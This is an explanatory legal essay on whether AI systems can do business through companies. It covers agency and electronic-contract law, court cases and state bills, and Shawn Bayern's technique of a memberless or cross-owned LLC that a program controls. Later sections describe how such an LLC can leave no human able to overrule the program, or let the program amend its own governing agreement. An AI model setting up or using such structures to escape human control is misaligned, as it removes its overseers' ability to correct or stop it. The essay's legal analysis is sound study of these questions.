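# Companies Run by AI: Memberless LLCs, DAOs and Whether AI Needs a Human Owner

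## What does it take to own property and make contracts?

An AI-run company is a company in which an AI system makes the business decisions, whoever owns it. No legal system lets an AI system own property or make contracts in its own name, so an AI that does business has needed a person or a company behind it. Since 2014 some legal scholars have argued that software could govern a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American company form, after its last human owner leaves. Wyoming has passed legislation for organisations that run partly on code, and in 2026 Delaware and Argentina drafted laws for companies managed by AI. These rules and proposals rest on a few ordinary ideas from private law, which covers contracts, property and injuries in everyday dealings between people and businesses.

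### Legal persons and their powers

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Kurki explains in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that Western legal systems recognise natural persons, meaning human beings from birth onwards, and artificial persons, such as companies and states. Artificial persons date back at least to Roman cities, which owned property and made contracts in their own name. Medieval monasteries also held property, although individual monks could not. Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies to be fictional persons, which meant, among other things, that nobody could excommunicate them.

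Only a few legal rights matter for doing business. In *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern lists the ability to make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, and employ others or work for them. Free speech and other constitutional rights are separate from these, although American politics tends to conflate the two kinds. European companies typically have no constitutional rights, and they trade without difficulty.

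Legal capacity is the power to hold or exercise particular rights, and someone can hold a right without being able to exercise it. In Kurki's example, an infant named Lauri can own property but cannot manage it, so his guardian, Maria, manages it in his name and has a duty to do so for his benefit. Many civil-law countries (those whose private law descends from Roman law) treat a child's property this way. Common-law countries such as England and the United States often use a trust instead, in which an adult trustee holds the property for the child.

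California's rules for minors show that a legislature can grant some legal capacities while limiting or withholding others. A minor there may make a contract in the same way as an adult but may later cancel ("disaffirm") it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*. Justia's *2009 California Family Code* (2009) lists things a minor cannot do, including making contracts about land and delegating a power to someone else. A minor may enforce rights in court as an adult would, except that a guardian must conduct the case, according to Justia's *2005 California Family Code Sections 6600-6602* (2005). A seventeen-year-old can therefore buy a bicycle but cannot contract to buy a house, and can sue the bicycle shop only through a guardian.

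Companies also lack some legal capacities. A company can own a chain of hotels and sign thousands of contracts, but nobody thinks two companies can marry, as Bayern (2016) remarks in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*. People, in turn, cannot merge as companies can. Whether something has legal capacity therefore depends on what the capacity is for.

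People also do much of their business through agents. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, and the agent's acts bind the principal so long as the agent has authority. If a collector sends a dealer to an auction to buy a painting and the dealer buys it, the collector owns the painting and owes the price. A company always needs somebody to act for it.

### What a company adds

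An adult can already own property and make contracts, but a company lets her keep business money and debts separate from her own. Kurki imagines Mary, a vet who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., for this purpose. Mary can then sign a lease either as herself or as Mary Inc., and the choice determines who owes the rent.

The details vary from place to place, and each US state has its own LLC statute. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014) is a template that state legislatures can enact, and its commentary makes it a convenient guide to LLCs. An LLC under this act has its own name, which must be distinguishable from other registered names on the state's records. It can sue in its own right, and its owners cannot remove that capacity by agreement.

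An LLC also owns its property separately from its owners. If it owns a warehouse, its owners hold interests in the LLC, not in the warehouse itself. This protects the business from its owners' personal debts. Someone who wins a judgment against one owner normally cannot seize the warehouse and can get only a charging order, a court order that diverts to the creditor whatever the company would have paid that owner. An LLC with a single owner has less protection, since the creditor may be able to take over the whole ownership interest.

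Limited liability works in the other direction and protects the owners from the company's debts, which an owner does not have to pay merely because he or she is an owner. But an owner who personally injures or defames someone is liable for it, and so is an owner who personally guarantees a loan. Courts can also "pierce the veil" and reach an owner's own assets, for example when the owner has been paying household bills from the company's account. An injured customer can therefore seek compensation from both the company and the individual who did the harm, though a liable individual may be harder to find when a program did it.

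Finally, a company can outlast the people who started it. The Uniform Law Commission gives an LLC "perpetual duration", a phrase it concedes is a misnomer. The owners can still vote to close the company, but one owner's death or departure does not by itself end it. Every owner and employee may change over the years while the company keeps the same name, bank account and leases.

### The parts of an LLC

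Suppose Rosa and Dev want to rent out kayaks. To form Larkspur Kayaks LLC, they file a certificate of organization, a short public form, with the state. The company comes into existence once the filing takes effect and at least one person has become a member.

The company's owners, called members, are Rosa and Dev. Unless they agree otherwise, they share any payout equally, and both must consent before the company does anything outside its ordinary business.

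A manager runs the business and need not be a member. Rosa and Dev don't want to run Larkspur themselves, so they appoint Imani, who owns no part of it. She sets the prices and orders the boats. Under the default rules, the members can remove her at any time without notice or a reason. A manager has to be a person in the legal sense but need not be human. The Uniform Law Commission notes that one LLC can manage another.

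The operating agreement is the contract among the members that sets the company's internal rules. It can be written, spoken or implied by how the members behave, and the members don't have to file it with the state, so outsiders may not know what it says. Rosa put up most of the money, and Larkspur's agreement gives her 80 percent of the payouts and Dev 20. Most of the rules just described are defaults that the members can change. They could require Imani to get approval for any purchase over $5,000, or refer some decisions to a computer program. This freedom to set their own rules is why LLCs appeal more than ordinary corporations to people who want to put software in charge.

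Every LLC must keep a registered agent with a place of business in the state, so that anyone suing the company knows where to deliver the papers. The agent passes the papers on, but the role gives the agent no say in the business.

When Imani orders twenty kayaks for Larkspur, the company is the principal and she is its agent, so Larkspur owns the kayaks and owes the money. Her actual authority comes from the operating agreement and from anything else the company has done that reasonably leads her to believe she may act for it. A company can also be bound by someone without actual authority if the company's conduct reasonably leads the other party to believe that person has it. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The Uniform Law Commission gives the example of David, one of two members of a small LLC, who orders paper clips in its name. His membership alone doesn't give the supplier reason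 to think he may commit the company. But if the company pays the invoice and David orders again, the supplier can cite that payment as a reason to believe he had authority. A private rule in the operating agreement may therefore be no defence against a supplier who never saw it.

Some groups keep their rules in code instead of filing paperwork with the state. A smart contract is a program that carries out its terms automatically on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. For example, it can hold a buyer's payment and release it when a digital asset arrives. Despite the name, a smart contract isn't necessarily a contract that a court would enforce.

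A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that holds its rules and funds in smart contracts. An early one, a venture fund on the Ethereum blockchain, was known as "the DAO". Bayern considers the legal position of such groups unclear. In Bayern's view, unregistered DAOs probably either have no legal status or are unincorporated nonprofit associations or general partnerships. Being a general partnership would be alarming for participants because it would not give them limited liability.

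### Title, control and benefit

In a one-person business, the same human being owns the assets, makes the decisions and keeps the profit. These three parts of ownership are legal title, control and benefit, and the law has long allowed different people to hold them.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trader | The trader | The trader | The trader |
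| Lauri's property, in a civil-law country | Lauri | Maria, his guardian | Lauri |
| A trust | The trustee | The trustee, within the trust's terms | The beneficiary |
| Larkspur Kayaks | The company | Imani from day to day, Rosa and Dev in the end | Rosa and Dev |

LLC law lets the members take the separation further. Suppose Rosa gives her brother her right to payouts. He receives 80 percent of whatever Larkspur distributes, but he has no vote and, while the business is running, no right to see its records. Rosa is still a member and keeps her vote. Someone can also join an LLC as a member without taking a financial stake. Bayern points out that an LLC could probably have several members, none of whom has any power, because the operating agreement gives them none or makes it depend on conditions they can never meet in practice.

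Control matters more than it appears to in the table, because whoever has it can greatly affect the benefit. Under the Uniform Law Commission's act, nobody is entitled to a payout from a running LLC unless the company decides to make one. A 2013 Texas appeal, discussed in the commentary, shows how this can affect someone in the brother's position. A woman's divorce had given her a right to share in an LLC's profits but had not made her a member. The member in charge paid himself $100,000 for management work he had not done and paid her nothing, although more than $250,000 in profit had built up. She won mainly because the company's agreement called for quarterly payouts of spare cash, and she might well have lost under a less generous one.

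If a program replaces Imani, Larkspur still holds title to the kayaks and the bank account. Control is less simple, because running the business is separate from having the final say. The program may set every price and choose every supplier while Rosa and Dev can still switch it off, in which case it is roughly in the position of a hired manager whom the members can dismiss. It has the final say only if no member can overrule it or rewrite the agreement. Profits can stay in the company, where the program decides whether to spend them on boats, advertising or more computing power for itself, so the benefit does not depend on the program being able to enjoy money.

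People disagree about what these rules mean for AI. Some expect it to remain a tool, however capable it becomes, because only people and their companies can own property and make contracts, so anything an AI earns or buys must belong to somebody else. Others say that a company form gives software the same powers. Bayern concedes that a robot cannot hold title to a house in its own name, but argues that software can in practice get the abilities of a legal person under existing law by "inhabiting" an LLC. The most ambitious version uses a memberless LLC, one that continues to exist after its last member has gone. The question is whether legal incapacity keeps AI economically dependent on people or whether a company form removes that dependence. For Larkspur, the question is whether the program could keep renting out kayaks if Rosa and Dev both left.

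## Can an AI system own or contract in its own name today?

An AI system cannot own property or contract in its own name today. A program that rents out Larkspur's kayaks, for example, cannot own the boats or be a party to the rentals. The rentals are still binding contracts because the law treats the program's actions as those of whoever uses it. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules in the 1990s for online shops and automatic ordering systems, and the same rules now cover AI.

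### Contracts that no human being reads

Suppose a customer books a kayak on Larkspur's website at midnight, when everyone at Larkspur is asleep. A contract normally needs two parties who intend to be bound, so one might doubt that the booking is binding. American states addressed this doubt through the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, another template for state legislatures. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted UETA, and its rules extend to AI shopping agents.

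Under UETA, the booking program is an "electronic agent", meaning a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without human review. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A human customer can also contract with a program. According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, so Rosa and Dev supplied it when they put the booking program online. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and processes the shipment because the order falls within preset limits. The contract binds both firms, although nobody at either one saw the order.

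The commissioners describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. They also foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could read the definition of an electronic agent with such abilities in mind. A court could rely on that remark to treat a modern AI system as an electronic agent. Making the system a party would be much harder, because a transaction under UETA takes place between two or more persons. The act defines a person to include individuals, corporations, LLCs, government agencies and "any other legal or commercial entity". Two programs trading with each other on nobody's behalf would therefore fall outside the act. A program trading for an LLC falls within it, and the definition of a person doesn't depend on who, if anyone, owns or controls the LLC.

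Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because electronic agents made it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines who that person is. Neither statute guarantees that a particular contract will be enforceable, because ordinary contract law still determines what its terms are and whether a mistake undoes them.

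### Why a program is not an agent in law

Under current American law, a program that replaces Imani does not take over her legal role as Larkspur's agent. The usual authority is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that, under the Restatement, both principal and agent must be legal persons. A computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and counts as an instrumentality of its user, as an animal or a tool does.

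Powell thinks the law should change. The Restatement qualifies its treatment of programs with the words "at present", which Powell takes to refer to automated systems that follow fixed instructions, as opposed to autonomous ones that can cope with unplanned events. Software does seem to have moved that far since 2006. But legal capacity has never depended on ability alone. A seventeen-year-old in California may be able to negotiate the purchase of a house and still cannot contract for one. Greater ability is a reason for a court or legislature to grant capacity, but none has yet granted it to an AI system. Powell's fallback is to reach the same result indirectly, through an LLC that software controls.

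Another obstacle is consent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that agency is a relationship both sides agree to, in which the agent accepts the principal's control and owes the principal loyalty. The paper also stresses that the law manages human agents partly through consequences. A principal can dismiss a bad agent, and an agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who is authorised to spend up to $100 on sending a document but spends $150. If the assistant lacked the authority to do so, the assistant owes the extra $50.

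A program has no money of its own and cannot owe a debt. If it buys something against the user's instructions, the user bears the loss unless the seller gives a refund or the software's supplier is responsible. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. If a human assistant had done that against instructions, the shopper could at least have asked the assistant to pay the difference. In this respect, denying AI legal capacity makes delegating to it riskier for the user than hiring a person.

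### The United Nations' model law

The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. It covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, such as most modern AI.

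Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no human reviewed or intervened in its formation. Article 7 attributes the system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The official guide interprets this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from what it did. If Larkspur rents its AI from a large technology company, Larkspur will usually be the user, and other law governs any complaint it has against the supplier.

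UNCITRAL is blunter than the American drafters about the software's status. Its guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". UNCITRAL's drafters also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest to a reader that a system has a will of its own.

A user also cannot disown an action merely because it was unexpected. Countries can soften this rule by enacting the optional article 8, which prevents the other side from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose Larkspur's program offers its old kayaks for sale at 90 cents each instead of $900. A dealer who immediately orders all forty probably cannot hold Larkspur to that price. If the program instead rents a kayak to a tourist for an afternoon at 10 percent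 less than usual, Larkspur is probably bound.

The commission also considered a general rule for establishing what a party knew or intended when a machine handled the transaction, but eventually left the matter to judges. A court in Singapore had already faced the question by then.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 was a firm that traded on it using its own software. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off the market data behind many of the exchange's prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. Quoine's system then wrongly classified some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little collateral, and it began closing their positions at the best price available. That price came from B2C2's program, in which the programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another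 cryptocurrency, in case there were too few offers in the market. The trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's own terms made completed trades irreversible, so Quoine needed grounds for reversing these. It argued that the customers on the other side had mistakenly believed they would trade at close to the market price, and that B2C2 knew this. In common-law countries a contract can fail if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

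In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had chosen an extreme price, but he had not done so knowing that someone would accept it by mistake, or to exploit such a mistake. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

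The majority's rule works well for deterministic programs like B2C2's. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so it made sense to ask what he had in mind. It is much less clear whose mind a court should examine when a company gives a general-purpose AI model a budget and tells it to trade profitably. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the deal, and the company's staff may know only the instruction they gave. The trial judge in *Quoine* recognised that the law might have to develop for programs that could be said to have a mind of their own. Even then, the dispute would be about what the company knew, and nobody in *Quoine* suggested that the program was itself a party.

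### Blaming the software

Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for itself. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares for a flight to Toronto. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, set out on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel.

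Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it.

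The decision binds no other court, and Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. It is still a useful example because Air Canada's argument would have left Moffatt with a claim against something that had no money and that he could not sue.

California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by claiming that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The injured person must still prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault. If Larkspur's program sends a beginner out in a storm, Larkspur cannot defend itself by claiming that the program acted on its own, though it can still argue that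 the forecast was good.

### Inventions and artworks

A contract made through an AI nearly always binds some person or company, but denying an AI legal capacity can leave nobody holding the rights to an invention or creative work. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested this in several countries. He filed patent applications naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor, and he tried to register copyright in a picture, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author.

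In *Thaler v Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court held that an inventor under the Patent Act must be a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023. Britain's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British patent law in December 2023, and also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned the invention because he owned the machine. The judges declined to extend to inventions the rule that whoever owns an apple tree owns its apples.

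The copyright case, *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), ended similarly when the federal appeals court in Washington held that an author must be human. The court relied partly on the Copyright Act, which makes the author the first owner, usually ties the term of protection to the author's lifespan, and requires a signature to transfer the right. These provisions make little sense for a machine that cannot own property, die or sign. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

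The courts in Thaler's cases did not have to decide how much human involvement a patent or copyright requires, because he insisted that no human had invented or created the things he sought to protect. People can still patent inventions and claim copyright in works that they make with AI's help. Companies can own patents and copyrights, so an AI-run company can also buy them from others. But it may be unable to stop competitors from copying a logo that its software designed entirely alone.

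### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

Under Idaho law, AI "shall not be granted personhood", and neither shall nonhuman animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". In Utah, a government body may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI. The same ban also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather. North Dakota excluded AI from its general statutory definition of a person, which still includes organisations.

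None of these laws seems to apply to an ordinary company run by software. If Rosa and Dev form Larkspur in Boise and let a program make every business decision, Larkspur is a legal person because it is an LLC, but Idaho has not granted personhood to the program. An opponent could at most argue that a company with no people left in it is just an AI system under another name. Utah's ban on "recognizing" personhood in AI gives that argument a little support, but a judge would have to look past the company's registration to accept it.

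Tennessee's 2026 bill would do even less to such a company. It would exclude AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). A company isn't a natural person anyway. The bill passed both chambers by large margins and went to the governor on April 15. It was unsigned on April 26, and The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending at the end of June.

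In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard argued that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The state's House passed an AI consciousness bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The bill appears to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the state had enacted almost no rules on AI by June and quotes Maynard on reworking some of his ideas for another year.

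Bills in Ohio and Missouri deal more directly with AI-run companies. According to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025), Ohio's House Bill 469 would prohibit appointing an AI system to a management role in a corporation or other organisation, and would bar AI from owning property. Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (2026) reports that Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company and from holding title to real estate, intellectual property or digital assets. The Regulatory Review listed both bills as pending in June 2026.

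The property clauses would change little, because an AI system already cannot own property, and Larkspur's kayaks belong to Larkspur. The management clauses would stop Rosa and Dev from naming the program as manager, but they might not stop Imani from remaining manager in name and approving whatever the program proposes. A legislature that wanted to prevent that would have to regulate how a company makes decisions as well as who holds its offices.

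### The trustee who only signs

Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, described this kind of arrangement in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), when, he wrote, the question was only theoretical. He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and imagined it happening in stages. At first, a program helps a human trustee choose investments and send out payments. It does this so well that people setting up trusts begin to instruct the trustee to follow the program's advice, and the trustee does little more than sign. Eventually somebody proposes making the program the trustee so that the trust no longer has to pay a human to sign.

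Solum considered two main objections to an AI serving as trustee. The first was that an AI could not take responsibility, since a beneficiary who lost money would have nobody to sue. He thought insurance might answer much of this, although it would not make punishing a program meaningful. The second was that a trustee sometimes needs judgement, for example when circumstances change in ways the trust's founder did not foresee, or when following the terms exactly would be unfair. He thought this objection was weaker for the many trusts that involve few hard choices.

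Present law prevents the last of Solum's stages, in which the program itself is the trustee, because a trustee has to hold title and a program cannot. It does much less to prevent the middle stage, in which a human trustee follows the program blindly. That trustee may breach a duty to the beneficiaries, but the duty comes from trust law, and the rules on electronic contracts contain nothing like it. Section 14 of UETA applies even when no individual knew of the deal. UNCITRAL notes that its model law does not itself require human oversight, though it leaves countries free to require it in other laws.

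So an AI's incapacity determines who owes the money, but it does not limit how many deals the AI makes or require anyone to review them. If Larkspur has sixty kayaks and its program takes nine thousand bookings over a holiday weekend, Larkspur is clearly the party in breach. Preventing the breach depends on Rosa and Dev noticing in time, or on the prospect of lawsuits making them careful. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as monitoring and the threat of enforcement, will work well on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. The threat of enforcement also works only if someone behind the company stands to lose from its mistakes.

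## How could an LLC be left with no human members?

A single person can form an LLC and later leave it. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed using this to give software a company of its own. Bitcoin prompted the idea because digital currency, he argued, lets software do business for itself without a bank or a human account holder. The program behind a network of vending machines, for example, could control a large sum in bitcoin. The program could not legally own the money, but an LLC could, so Bayern suggested an LLC with no members as a legal shell for such a program.

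### From one member to none

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular program determines, within any limits the agreement sets.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment the program runs on and any intellectual property in the program.
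4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

Customers can still sue this company, and the state can still regulate or dissolve it, but nobody inside it can overrule the program.

Forming the company and giving it property are now routine, although one-owner companies were once controversial and lawyers in the 1930s had trouble finding any statute that clearly allowed them. The dispute is about the last member's withdrawal, because critics doubt that a court would let the company continue without members.

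Bayern uses a member-managed LLC because a manager has to be a legal person, which the program is not. Under the uniform act, an LLC is member-managed unless it chooses to have managers. The members run such a company by default, but the operating agreement can instead require the company to do what the program determines, without giving the program any office.

A careful founder would also change some of the default rules on leaving. Under NCCUSL's *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), an earlier version of the Uniform Law Commission's template, a member can leave at any time, but leaving before the company has closed is normally "wrongful" and makes the member liable to the company for any resulting damage. By default, a founder who leaves also loses her vote but keeps her right to payouts. If she wants the company to keep all its profits, the agreement has to cancel that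 right or provide that the company makes no payouts.

### Turning a program's output into a company's act

Bayern's technique depends on his argument, in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law*, that an agreement can give legal effect to the "arbitrary discernible states of an algorithm". In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues named this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle".

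Agreements often make someone's obligations depend on a fact that nobody knows when they sign. For example, an employment contract can raise a salary each January by the rate of inflation, and payroll software can apply the rise without anyone deciding to grant it. A program's output can also be such a fact. An operating agreement can therefore provide that the company will buy a server if a program outputs "buy", or that the company will enter any contract the program selects.

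The principle does not require the program to be intelligent. Bayern argues in *Business Law Beyond Business* that a dog can control a company if the operating agreement specifies conditions the dog can trigger. The agreement might require the company's shares to be sold whenever the dog presses a particular button. The procedure does not need a computer either, since people could carry it out by hand.

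Other people must be able to verify what the output was. This is easy with a button but takes more care with a modern AI model, which may answer the same question differently on different days and which its developer may replace with a new version. The agreement would need to identify the model and specify which of its outputs count as decisions. It could, for example, count only instructions that carry a particular digital signature.

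Lauren Scholz, another law professor, has argued that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that a drafter can make this one as definite as necessary. His reply is convincing for a program that applies a price list, but less so for an agreement that tells the company to do whatever an AI decides is best, because a judge might not be able to tell whether the company had followed the agreement.

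### A storage company, clause by clause

Bayern and colleagues give the example of an automated file-storage service that takes payment online, perhaps in cryptocurrency, rents space from large providers such as Amazon or Oracle, and returns customers' files on request. Suppose a programmer named Nora builds such a service. She forms Pinebox Storage LLC, gives it the software and $20,000 in cryptocurrency, and writes its operating agreement. Under clause 1, an instruction from the program is a decision of the company if it carries the company's digital signature. Other clauses cover the specific tasks Pinebox will have to do.

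| Event | Clause that covers it | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| A customer orders a terabyte of storage for $6 a month | Clause 2: the company accepts any order the program accepts | A contract between the customer and Pinebox |
| The program rents a terabyte from a supplier for $4 a month | Clause 3: the company enters any storage contract the program selects, if it has the money to pay | A contract between Pinebox and the supplier |
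| The supplier's bill arrives | Clause 4: the program may spend company money on company debts | Pinebox pays what it owes |
| A customer sues over lost files | Clause 5: a law firm that Nora hired in advance defends any lawsuit | The firm acts for Pinebox |
| $2 a month is left over | Clause 6: the company makes no payouts | Pinebox keeps the money |

These clauses determine what counts as a decision inside Pinebox. The supplier has never seen them and doesn't need to, because the program is Pinebox's electronic agent under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The deals the program makes with the supplier's computer therefore bind Pinebox.

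The law firm matters because a company that does not respond to a lawsuit can lose automatically. Bayern suggests hiring a lawyer from the start, with power only to defend the company, so that a simple program would not have to recognise a lawsuit and find someone to handle it.

When Nora withdraws, none of these contracts changes, because she was never a party to them. But the operating agreement becomes much harder to change, because amending it normally takes the consent of all the members and Pinebox no longer has any. If Amazon started to require a kind of contract that clause 3 does not cover, the program could not rewrite the clause. Nora can prevent this by including a method of amendment, since NCCUSL allows an operating agreement to set the "means and conditions" for changing it. She could let the program amend the agreement, or require approval from an outsider she trusts.

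### The 90-day rule

Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Pinebox would have to begin closing about three months after Nora left unless its operating agreement overrode this rule, which Bayern argues it can do. The operating agreement governs the company's activities and its relations with its members, and the act covers whatever the agreement leaves out. The act lists the rules an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them.

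The section numbers differ between the 2006 text and the amended text of 2013:

| Rule | 2006 text | 2013 text |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution after 90 days without members | § 701(a)(3) | § 701(a)(3), with a new exception |
| What the operating agreement governs | § 110(a) | § 105(a) |
| What it cannot change | § 110(c) | § 105(c) |
| Protected grounds for dissolution | § 701(a)(4) and (5), both for court orders | § 701(a)(4), for court orders, and § 701(a)(5), for dissolution by state officials |
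| Protected duty to wind up once dissolved | § 702(a) and (b)(1) | § 702(a), (b)(1) and (e) |

The drafters' commentary supports Bayern on this point. In 2013 the Uniform Law Commission wrote that section 701 consists of default rules, except for paragraphs (a)(4) and (5), and that companies commonly vary the causes of dissolution. The commentary is persuasive but isn't law, and the template becomes law only when a state enacts it. The Iowa Legislature's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, §489.105*, for example, is that state's own version of section 105. Nora would have to check that her state had not added the 90-day rule to the protected list.

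The protected grounds for dissolution would do little to restrain Pinebox. A court can dissolve an LLC whose controllers act fraudulently, and no operating agreement can remove that ground. But the act requires a member to apply for the order, and Pinebox has no members. State officials could still dissolve it, for instance if it stopped filing annual reports.

Under the exception added in 2013, the company survives if, within the 90 days, the people who hold most of the rights to payouts agree to admit a new member and that member joins. If Nora had kept her right to payouts, she could use this exception to make herself a member again. That might reassure her, but the program would also depend on her decision during those 90 days.

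If Nora forgot to override the 90-day rule, Pinebox would still exist on day 91. Dissolution begins a period called winding up, in which a company pays its debts, sells its property and distributes what is left. Meanwhile, it can keep the business going for a "reasonable time". The Uniform Law Commission notes that courts have set no fixed deadline in comparable partnership cases. Bayern points out that winding up can take years and that a program could control the company throughout. This is still a weak fallback, because the company's only remaining purpose would be to close and the program could lose control before then. The act gives Nora's legal representative the first opportunity to take charge, with the powers of a sole manager, and a court can appoint someone if nobody else does.

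### Delaware, New York and other states

Delaware and New York take the opposite approach in their own LLC statutes. Under section 18-801 of Delaware's LLC act and section 701 of New York's, an LLC with no members dissolves unless someone takes the last member's place within 90 days in Delaware or 180 days in New York. In either state, the operating agreement can set a different period. The law treats the replacement as having joined when the last member left.

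Bayern and colleagues read New York's wording as permission to remain without members for as long as the agreement provides. If they are right, Pinebox's agreement could allow a gap of 200 years. A company might well carry on normally during such a gap. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern imagines a wealthy family's LLC whose employees keep working while a separate process chooses the next members, and he doubts that anyone would object. But these statutes let the company continue only if a new member eventually joins. They suit a founder who wants a long gap better than one who wants no members ever again, so the uniform act is the safer choice for Nora.

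Some states go further in recognising LLCs without members. Bayern reports that Virginia's statute allows an LLC to begin with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member. Minnesota's 90-day period starts only after the first member has joined. Lawyers use such rules to form "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until a client needs one.

The 2006 uniform act allows someone to file an LLC's certificate before the LLC has a member, but the certificate does not take effect until a member joins, and it lapses if nobody joins in time. An empty shelf company under the act is therefore closer to a reserved name than to a working business. Bayern overstates what the act does when he also counts it as allowing LLCs to begin without members.

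### Keeping members who cannot interfere

Bayern has two other designs for founders who don't want to rely on a company with no members. The simpler one uses two LLCs that own each other. Nora would form Pinebox and a second company, Oakbox, and give each an operating agreement requiring it to follow the program. She would then make each company a member of the other and withdraw from both. Each company would still have one member, so the 90-day period would never start.

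Corporate law has long restricted this kind of arrangement because directors could use it to keep themselves in power. If one corporation controls another, the second generally cannot vote its shares in the first. LLC statutes typically contain no such rule, and Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote, since the operating agreements already direct both. Votes would still be useful for amending those agreements. Pinebox's member is Oakbox, which acts through the program. If Pinebox's agreement can change only with its member's consent, the program could give that consent and rewrite the rules that govern it, unless Nora had ruled this out.

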